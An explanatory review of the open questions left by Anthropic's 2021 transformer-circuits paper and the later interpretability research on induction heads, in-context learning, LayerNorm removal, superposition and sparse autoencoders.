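# Open questions left by "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" and what became of them

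## December 2021: what the paper explained and what it left open

On 22 December 2021, the AI company Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. It tries to work out what trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, compute by examining the numbers inside them. Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. The paper compares it to reverse engineering, which means recovering something like readable source code from a compiled program. An earlier project, the Distill Circuits thread, had tried this on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no comparable project for language models.

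"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used example models that had at most two layers and lacked one of the two usual kinds of layer. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, had 96 layers. The paper could trace the small models' predictions back to their weights (the numbers that training sets). It could explain only fragments of full-size models, for reasons given in its closing section and in various asides and appendices.

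### From text to prediction

A language model of this kind predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in most of the paper's models. This vector starts the token's residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the result into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one.

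A standard transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from earlier tokens' streams to the current token's. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each token's vector separately, and its hidden units are called neurons. The paper's example models have only attention layers.

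Much of the paper's mathematics depends on the residual stream being a running sum. Because nothing happens to the stream between layers, multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer gives the direct connection between them. For the same reason, individual coordinates of the stream have no meaning of their own. If one rotated the whole space and every matrix that touches it to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before.

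### What a single head does

Textbooks describe an attention head with four matrices. W_Q turns the current token's vector into a query, and W_K turns each available token's vector into a key. The dot product of the query and a key is an attention score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, which form the attention pattern A. W_V turns each token's vector into a value, the head averages the values using the weights in A, and W_O maps the average back into the residual stream.

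Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these matrices only act in pairs. If x_i is the current token's vector and x_j is the vector of a token that the head might attend to, the score is x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j. It depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. The output is the sum over j of A(i,j) W_O W_V x_j, which depends on W_O and W_V only through W_OV = W_O W_V. Neel Nanda, a coauthor, said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that doubling W_K and halving W_Q would change nothing, and that queries and keys are therefore not worth interpreting separately.

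This splits a head into two circuits. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what the head copies and how that changes the output. The only nonlinear step is the softmax that produces A. If one records the attention patterns from a run and holds them fixed, the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of the input tokens, leaving aside LayerNorm, a rescaling step discussed below.

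### One layer: path expansion and skip-trigrams

A model with no layers at all embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are W_U W_E t, where t marks which token is present. The best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. With one attention layer, the model is a product of three factors (embed, attend, unembed), and the authors multiplied the product out into a sum:

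logits at position i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h(i,j) · W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

This is path expansion, in which each term is a separate route from input token to output score. The direct path, W_U W_E, skips the attention layer and can affect only bigram statistics, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head h adds one more term. In full transformers, the direct path probably accounts for a smaller share of bigram prediction. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models of up to a billion parameters for the parts that make bigram predictions and found them concentrated in the first MLP layer.

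Each head's term involves two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. W_E^T W_QK W_E gives the attention score for any pair of tokens, and W_U W_OV W_E gives the change in every output score when the head attends to a given token. Together, the tables describe skip-trigrams, the paper's name for patterns of three tokens in which the first may be far before the other two. In "keep … in mind", the head at "in" attends to "keep" and raises the score of "mind".

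By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying, meaning that they raised the score of whatever token they attended to. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) illustrated this with the prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor", where a head has learned to attend from "Doctor" to common surnames and so copies "Smith". Some heads could also copy a word that was tokenised differently the second time. The tokeniser had a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph", and these heads had learned to attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and then predict "alph".

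The tables also showed a systematic error. A head's effect on three tokens has the factored form f(a,b,c) = f1(a,b) · f2(a,c), where a is the earlier token, b the current one and c the prediction. Suppose a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Then f1 is high for "keep" with "in" or "at", and f2 is high for "keep" with "mind" or "bay". Because neither factor depends on both b and c, the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reported many such cases, but did not measure how much the errors hurt the model's predictions or test whether large models make them too.

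"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" claimed to understand one-layer models in the sense that one can understand a giant linear regression, or a large database that one knows how to query. The paper said "there's no longer any algorithmic mystery", but the tables contain far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

Even this claim turned out to be slightly too strong. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, pointed out that attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others. The post's example is a language with only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Knowing only one of the letters before Q leaves T and F equally likely, so no sum of skip-trigrams can predict the last letter, but two heads in one layer can. When B is present, the first head attends almost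 entirely to B and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and writes T for C and F for D. The second head attends almost entirely to A when A is present, and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and writes F for C and T for D.

One of the paper's authors replied that this was competition between skip-trigrams, which the paper was not meant to present as independent, and admitted not having realised that competition could produce such behaviour. The counterexample holds, but it is less clear how much it matters for real text. The post mentions an informal check on trained models, in which the skip-trigram description was "somewhat but not excellently" accurate.

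### Two layers: the induction head

One-layer models rely on memorised associations to copy. If Smith becomes "Gigamuru", a name that never occurred in training, a one-layer model has no association to use, as Quanta Magazine explained. Two-layer models can handle the new name because a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" called this composition. In Q-composition a head uses earlier output to form its queries, in K-composition its keys, and in V-composition its values.

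Nanda's example on AXRP was the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Suppose earlier layers have recorded at "of" that a city name comes next, and at "Tower" that this is a famous landmark and that it is in Paris. A later head could build its query from "a city comes next" (Q-composition), match it against a key built from "famous landmark" (K-composition) and move "in Paris" to the current position (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where a head attends. V-composition chains two movements of information into one, so the pair acts like an extra "virtual attention head".

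"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that its two-layer model used composition mainly to form induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. For example, in the sequence "James Bond met James", the model has to predict the fifth token. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from every position to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token into the current position. The induction head in the second layer builds its keys from this information, while its query at position 4 comes from the current token, "James".

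| Position | Token | Note from the previous-token head | Matches the query "James"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | James | start of text | no |
| 2 | Bond | preceded by "James" | yes |
| 3 | met | preceded by "Bond" | no |
| 4 | James | preceded by "met" | no |

The match is at position 2, so the induction head attends to "Bond", and its copying OV circuit raises the score of "Bond" as the next token. K-composition with the previous-token head has shifted the keys by one position. Without that head, the query would match "James" at position 1.

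The previous-token head adds the term t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_OV' W_E) t_(j−1) to the attention score from position i to position j, where W_OV' is that head's OV matrix. If the matrix in brackets has large diagonal entries, which pair each token with itself, the score is high exactly when the token before position j is the same as the token at position i. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used eigenvalues to check the weights of its induction heads for this matching pattern and for copying, and found both in every head.

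*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* also tested the induction heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated three times. Ordinary facts about language don't help with such input, but on the repeats the heads still attended to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token. When there is no earlier copy, an induction head attends to the start of the text and does nothing. The paper never defined "induction head" exactly. The follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, used this test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier copy and raises that token's score.

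The account of this model was slightly too simple. The original diagram showed only one important link between the layers, K-composition with a single previous-token head. A bug in the team's matrix library had hidden others, and the corrected diagram shows two of the induction heads also using a head that attends to the last several tokens. The mechanism in the table still holds, but some heads match on more than one preceding token. Saanum (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, also reported heads that take into account the tokens before the matched one.

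### The open questions

The biggest gap was the MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Path expansion needs linear steps, and the neurons' activation function is not linear. For a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues could still write down which tokens excite a given neuron and how that neuron changes the logits. But they had found few neurons whose activity had a recognisable meaning, apart from some about 5% of the way through a model that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Since many attention heads interact with MLP layers, they estimated that they could explain less than the remaining third of the parameters without accounting for the MLPs.

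"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also left open how to separate the features in the residual stream. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the stream is carrying messages from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. The paper concluded that these messages must be in superposition, meaning that the stream holds more features than it has dimensions by storing them along slightly overlapping directions. The team worked around the problem by multiplying together the weights that write to and read from the stream, instead of interpreting the stream itself. Chris Olah, who led the project, wrote in a February 2023 note that the team had suspected superposition was also why the MLP neurons were hard to interpret.

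A third question was whether induction heads explain in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's use of material in its prompt to predict better, without any change to its weights. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reported that large models also form many induction heads and that these appear to be a central driver of in-context learning at every size, but it left the evidence for the next paper. *Transformer Circuits*, a commentary written on the paper's release, was enthusiastic about the finding and described how such simple heads combine into the more complex behaviour of large models as "a big open research question". It also raised the question of whether a model made only of induction heads could in principle compute anything a computer can.

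Even a fully expanded head was hard to understand as a whole, because each of its tables has about 2.5 billion entries. The analysis mostly relied on the largest ones. The paper expressed hope that some matrix decomposition would compress the tables, but had no clear candidate. Copying, the main target for automatic detection, was hard to define cleanly, since heads in slightly larger models copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words instead of copying individual tokens.

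Some of the paper's simplifications caused difficulties later. Biases, the constants that layers add, fold into the weights without difficulty. LayerNorm, the step that rescales a token's vector before each layer reads it, also folds in, except for a scaling factor that varies from token to token and makes routes through different layers hard to compare. The equations also leave out how a model encodes each token's position, because there were several competing methods, but the method determines which algorithms a model can learn. Companion exercises on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describe a second way to build an induction head, in which one head copies the position of the current token's earlier occurrence, and a later head adds one to that position and attends there. This works only if the residual stream stores positions, which it did not do in the paper's models.

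Deeper models are also harder to analyze because they have more paths. The number of single heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of pairs linked by V-composition grows with its square and the number of triples with its cube. Such pairs contributed little in the two-layer model, though "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" predicted that they would matter more in larger ones. In 2023, Nanda called the full expansion a "combinatorial explosion" on AXRP and said that nobody could reasonably interpret all of it. He thought the aim was to choose meaningful endpoints and follow the paths between them.

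These questions bear on whether the method could ever work on the models people use. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" was motivated by safety. Developers and users were still discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in large models years after training, and the paper was written in the hope that reverse engineering would explain such problems, reveal new ones and perhaps predict those of systems not yet built. Its closest example was the "keep … in bay" error, a failure that could be read from the weights. It described its work as still "a very long way" from fully reverse engineering a realistic model. Three months later, Olsson and colleagues turned to larger models and found that many layers and MLPs made the exact circuitry much harder to pin down, so they relied on indirect evidence from experiments instead.

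## From 2022: attention heads and in-context learning in larger models

In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. The answer turned out to depend on the definition of in-context learning. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model handles a new case of a task after seeing several worked examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured it more broadly, as how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than near its start.

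"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. The paper tracked this gap through the training of 34 models. In models with more than one layer, it rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 nats (units of the natural logarithm) to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The gap hardly changed after this rise, and it was similar in small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there.

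One-layer models never showed the jump. That fits the hypothesis, because an induction head normally needs a head in an earlier layer to work with. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, later proved that one layer can do the task only if its size, measured as the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the bits of precision, grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers can do it with a constant number of heads, a constant width, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

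In the proof, Alice knows a string of k bits and Bob knows only a position in it. If only Alice can send a message, it must be at least k bits long to guarantee that Bob learns the bit at his position. The proof turns this into an induction task by placing a question mark before the bit Bob needs, a zero before each of the others, and another question mark at the end of the sequence. A model that performs induction must then output the bit Bob needs. But in a single layer, each head only takes a weighted average over tokens, and Alice can work out her tokens' contribution to that average without knowing Bob's position. She could send those few numbers for each head instead of her string, so the numbers for all the heads together must hold on the order of k bits.

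Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. In these "smeared key" models, each head's key at position j became s·k_j + (1−s)·k_(j−1), where s is a learned value between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training than they did without the change.

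The most direct evidence came from ablation, which means removing a component or replacing its output to measure what it contributes. Small attention-only models lost almost all of their in-context learning without their induction heads. Small models with MLP layers also lost much of it, though this result is harder to interpret because MLP layers may use the heads' output. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For those models, the evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, based on as few as 15 snapshots of training. The researchers acknowledged that both changes might have a common cause, such as the model first learning to combine layers.

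"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes induction heads in its largest model that did more than copy. One head, given a sentence in English, French and German, attended to the earlier word whose translation should come next. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These examples made it plausible that models could learn tasks from examples through induction with looser matching, but a few selected heads can't show how much of that learning induction explains.

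### Copying and learning from examples

In some few-shot tasks, the model can't copy the answer from the prompt. For example, it has to complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Work from 2023 and 2024 had identified another kind of head, called function-vector heads, that seemed suited to such tasks. These heads carry a compact representation of the task, and adding their output to a run without examples can make the model perform it.

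In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer taught the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. A head scored highly if this helped the model give the correct answer.

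The top 2% of heads on each measure barely overlapped, and did not overlap at all in seven models. But the scores were correlated, so removing the strongest induction heads could also remove function-vector heads, which represent the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it much more, and the difference grew with model size. The two kinds had similar effects only in the smallest model.

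The ranking reversed when they measured the loss difference between tokens 50 and 500 instead. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced that difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 result therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to refer to two different abilities.

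Induction heads might still help a model learn to use examples, even if the finished model hardly needs them to do so. In the Pythia family of open models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no function-vector heads turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads help the model develop function-vector heads, but testing this would require changing how the model is trained.

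In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text. For one of them, they ignored the loss on every token that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the text, since an induction head could have predicted it. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. They tested both models on repeated random tokens and on 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model has to generate an answer instead of extracting it from the prompt.

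| | Ordinary training | Copying signal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads that ever reached an induction score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Average accuracy on abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with examples that never contain the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The last two rows differ because some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples, and the ordinary model got part of its accuracy by copying it. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens copied almost as well as the ordinary one (93.5%), so less training signal alone does not explain the loss of copying.

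When Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the loss difference using only tokens that induction could not have predicted, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. Olsson and colleagues probably saw copying emerge early in training, more than in-context learning in general.

This is fairly strong evidence against the stepping-stone conjecture, at least the version in which a model must first go through an abrupt growth of induction heads. Function-vector heads still formed without that growth, and still mattered for the abstractive tasks. But the treatment weakened induction without eliminating it, and accuracy was low in both models. A harsher treatment also ignored near-repeats, which removed 52.5% of the signal. The resulting model did worse than the ordinarily trained one on 17 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference, but better on 16 of 26 when the examples never contained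 the answer.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from small open models and compared the damage to copying with that from removing random heads. Removing the induction head significantly impaired copying in three models, but the effect was weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer beside the head did comparable or greater damage. A weak effect from removing one head is hard to interpret, since other heads may perform the same function. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models of 1.7 billion parameters a built-in component for copying. These models copied better than ordinary models but had only 4 induction heads on a test with 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Models seem to develop many induction heads because their task requires copying, and fewer when another component does the copying.

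Induction heads explain much of literal copying, including most of what the 2022 in-context learning score measured. In models with more than a billion parameters, they explain little of how models learn a task from examples, and function-vector heads matter more.

Longer context may also help in ways that neither kind of head accounts for. A September note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared the features (properties of the input that a model represents) active on English paragraphs and their French translations. The features overlapped more on the last sentence than on the first. For unrelated paragraphs, they overlapped less on the last sentence. Together, these results suggest that the model's representation becomes more specific to the meaning of the text as the paragraph goes on. The note did not test which heads are responsible.

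### Reading a head from its weights

These experiments all involved running models on text, whereas Elhage and colleagues had wanted to recognise a head's function from the weights alone. They attempted this when they counted 10 copying heads out of 12, using the eigenvalues of M = W_U W_OV W_E, the matrix that gives a head's effect on every output score for each token it might attend to.

An eigenvector of M is a vector v for which Mv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. Here v is a weighted mixture of tokens. If λ is positive, attending to that mixture raises the scores of the same mixture. The mixture might contrast plural words with singular ones, so that plurals make plurals more likely and singulars less likely. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. A head is therefore unlikely to have nearly all positive eigenvalues by chance, and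 copying is the natural explanation.

M has about 50,000 rows and columns, so finding its eigenvalues directly takes a lot of computation. But everything a head copies passes through only 64 dimensions, so M = AB, where A = W_U W_O has 64 columns and B = W_V W_E has 64 rows. If ABv = λv, then multiplying both sides by B gives BA(Bv) = λ(Bv). Every nonzero eigenvalue of AB is therefore also an eigenvalue of BA, which is only 64 by 64, and the same argument works in reverse.

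Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that each token raises its own score, as Elhage and colleagues warned. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show why. Let

M = [[5, 4], [−2, −1]]

where each column gives the effect of attending to one token. The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, both positive. Yet the second column is (4, −1), so attending to the second token raises the first token's score by 4 and lowers its own by 1.

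The eigenvectors are (2, −1) and (1, −1), which point in nearly the same direction. The second token, (0, 1), equals the first eigenvector minus twice the second. M triples the first eigenvector and leaves the second unchanged, so it maps the token to (6, −3) − (2, −2) = (4, −1), and the token lowers its own score. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, positive eigenvalues would rule this out. Positive eigenvalues do guarantee copying on average, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the tokens' effects on their own scores. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal and at how often a token raises its own score the most. These checks supported the same conclusion.

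Misusing the same shortcut caused the error in their composition diagram. To measure how much one head reads from another, they multiplied the two heads' matrices and took the Frobenius norm of the product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To save time, their software reordered the product, which is valid when computing eigenvalues but can change the norm. For example, if A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], then AB is zero and BA is not. The resulting number happened to be large for the link between an induction head and a previous-token head, while filtering out other links.

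In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2025, Chris Olah used features instead of tokens to explain why the eigenvalue test had worked. Let X be a feature of the current token. The feature prev(X) indicates that the previous token had X, and the feature say(X) makes the model output something with X. A copying head turns X into say(X), and a previous-token head turns X into prev(X). An induction head also turns X into say(X), but its QK circuit matches X at the current token with prev(X) at an earlier one.

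In a small model, the token embeddings roughly serve as the simplest X features and the unembeddings as the matching say(X) features. M is then part of a larger matrix that maps features to features. For a copying head, this part should be roughly diagonal with positive entries, so its eigenvalues are positive. The note is a reinterpretation without new measurements, but it suggests why the test suits small models best. In larger models, a head may copy features that don't correspond to any single token.

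Others have since looked for functions besides copying. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced MAPS, a method that works without training or running the model. It can estimate how strongly each head implements a given operation, or propose what a given head mainly does. Across 20 operations in six language models, its estimates correlated with the heads' outputs on real text and were causally linked to the models' predictions. It also found heads that earlier studies of the same operations had missed. Human judges considered its descriptions plausible for most heads, though a plausible description may leave out much of what a head does.

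### Biases, positions and LayerNorm

Biases are the easiest to restore of the details that "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" left out. If we add a coordinate to the residual stream that always equals one, each bias becomes an extra column of weights that multiplies that coordinate.

Position is harder, because it can change the QK circuit itself. Many later models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If R_p is the rotation for position p, the attention score from position i to position j is

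(R_i W_Q x_i)^T (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T R_(j−i) W_K x_j

The middle part now depends on the distance between the tokens. A head therefore has a different QK matrix for each distance, and the plain product W_Q^T W_K applies only when a token attends to itself. The OV circuit stays the same. Elhage and colleagues avoided these "distorted QK matrices" by adding position information just before computing queries and keys. GPT-2 instead adds it to the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of the second kind of induction head, which copies a position and moves it forward by one.

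LayerNorm was the most troublesome detail. It transforms a token's vector x into γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where μ is the mean of the vector's entries, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned parameters. Subtracting the mean is linear, so only the division by σ cannot be folded into the weights. Every component that writes to the residual stream changes σ, which slightly affects everything that reads from the stream later.

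Researchers usually dealt with this by recording σ on a run and treating it as a constant. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried to make σ actually constant in GPT-2 small. Fixing σ in every layer at once damaged the model irreparably, but the model recovered when he fixed it gradually and kept training between steps. This took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The resulting model's loss was 0.03 higher on one dataset and 0.05 higher on another than that of a model with the same extra training that kept LayerNorm. He estimated that a 0.05 increase in loss is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

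*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended LayerNorm removal to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss rose by between 0.03 and 0.1 on text similar to the training data. On a broader dataset, the largest model made extremely overconfident errors on a very small number of sequences.

Heimersheim took his result as a sign that treating σ as constant probably hides nothing important. Baroni and colleagues found reason for more caution when they checked direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component adds directly to the output scores while holding the final σ fixed. In the original GPT-2 small, the estimates for attention heads were off by 49% of the true effect on average. Without LayerNorm the error was zero, which follows mathematically. So a model can learn to work without LayerNorm, even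 though holding σ fixed in an ordinary model gives poor estimates for single heads.

Removing LayerNorm did not improve the accuracy of attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effect of swapping internal values between two runs. The method's errors must therefore come mainly from other nonlinear steps. The altered models were also too confident. In GPT-2 medium, three neurons that normally help regulate confidence stopped having any effect, which indicates that they had worked through LayerNorm.

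Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, showed that one can also phase out normalization during a model's initial training. In models of 1 to 30 million parameters, removing it everywhere except before the output raised the loss by about 0.7 to 1.5%. The final normalization was harder to remove because it stops a model from lowering its loss just by enlarging all its output scores. A penalty that kept the scale near a fixed target could replace it, bringing the total increase in loss to about 0.8 to 1.8%. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody in this line of work has removed LayerNorm from a frontier model.

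## From 2022: superposition, learned features and the return to single neurons

The residual stream has few dimensions for the amount it has to carry. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to it outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues compared the dimensions to memory or bandwidth, because whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer deletes it. They also saw hints that some components do this deleting, which they called "memory management".

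A component can delete information by reading it and adding its negative. Some neurons had input and output weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions, as expected if they did this. Some attention heads mainly attended to the current token and had OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, so they reversed part of what they read. But Elhage and colleagues could not tell whether such components clear space in general or delete information only in particular situations.

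*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case of deletion in a four-layer model. It tracks the output b of one first-layer head by computing a·b/‖b‖², where a is the residual stream at some later point. The ratio is about 1 while the output is fully present and 0 when it is gone. It stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the first head's output. Subtracting that output from the six heads' value inputs kept the ratio at 0.91, so the heads were removing the output in response to reading it.

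Erasure can make direct logit attribution misleading, because the method counts what a head wrote even if later heads remove it. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head appeared to raise "bottom" above "top". This apparent effect did not change when Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text as input. They studied one head in one small model, so it remains unclear how common erasure is.

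Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, looked for the same thing in the neurons of 12 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. These neurons are gated, meaning that each has two input vectors, and its activation is

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector, w_out, and adds the result to the stream. When the gate is open, the neuron adds w_out if w_in · x is positive and subtracts it if w_in · x is negative. Later work calls these two cases the neuron's poles.

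In all 12 models, w_in and w_out tended to point in similar directions in the early-middle layers, so neurons there mostly strengthened what they detected or added something related. Near the end, the vectors tended to point in opposite directions, so neurons there tended to delete what they detected. This late deletion is unlikely to be for freeing up space, since few layers remain to use it. Gerstner and Schütze suggested that it removes attributes the next prediction doesn't need, but they compared layers using only the weights and ran no ablations to test the idea.

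### Features that share a dimension

A model can also fit more features into the residual stream by letting them share dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in networks small enough to understand completely.

Suppose a network has only one dimension in which to store two features, x1 and x2, which are zero when absent and positive when present. It can store h = x1 − x2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers x1 as ReLU(h) and x2 as ReLU(−h). If x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0, then h = 0.8, and the network recovers both values correctly. If x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3, then h = 0.5, and the network incorrectly recovers 0.5 and 0.

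Sharing a dimension works better when the two features rarely occur together. If x1 and x2 are each active 5% of the time, independently, both are active 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. A network that reserved the dimension for x1 would miss x2 5% of the time, so sharing makes errors 20 times rarer. If each feature were active half the time, sharing would only halve the error rate, from 50% to 25%.

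Larger toy networks show the same dependence on rarity. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, describes a network that had to store 400 features with 30 neurons. When the features were common, the network stored only 30 of them, one per neuron. As the features became rarer, it began to pack four into three neurons, or three into two.

Superposition could also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons will respond to several features.

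But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* pointed out. Suppose one feature raises the activations of two neurons equally, while another raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. There are only as many features as neurons, and the features don't interfere because their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular. Yet both neurons respond to both features.

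### Learned features and their critics

If neurons are mixtures, researchers need some way to find what they mix. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained for this purpose. It takes an activation vector a and computes f = ReLU(W_enc a + b), a list of feature strengths that is usually much longer than a. It then rebuilds the vector as â = W_dec f + c. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

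‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the columns form the dictionary. Their length is usually fixed, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

For example, let a = (3, 3). If the dictionary contains only the two axes, rebuilding a exactly takes strengths of 3 and 3, for a sum of 6. If it also contains the diagonal, one feature with a strength of √18, or about 4.2, is enough. Training therefore favours a diagonal feature when the two coordinates usually rise together.

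In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied this method to a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, about the simplest model that the 2021 analysis could not handle. It split the activations of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which had recognisable meanings, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model describe itself as the bridge. Transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations, developed from the same research.

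The reconstructions left out a lot. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a model's residual stream usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in loss require the most training.

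The features also depend on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. If "blue" and "square" often occur together, a larger dictionary has room for a "blue square" feature, which lowers the penalty in the same way as the diagonal above. In 2025, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues broke a feature for Einstein down into features such as "scientist" and "Germany". It isn't clear which level of detail, if either, the model uses.

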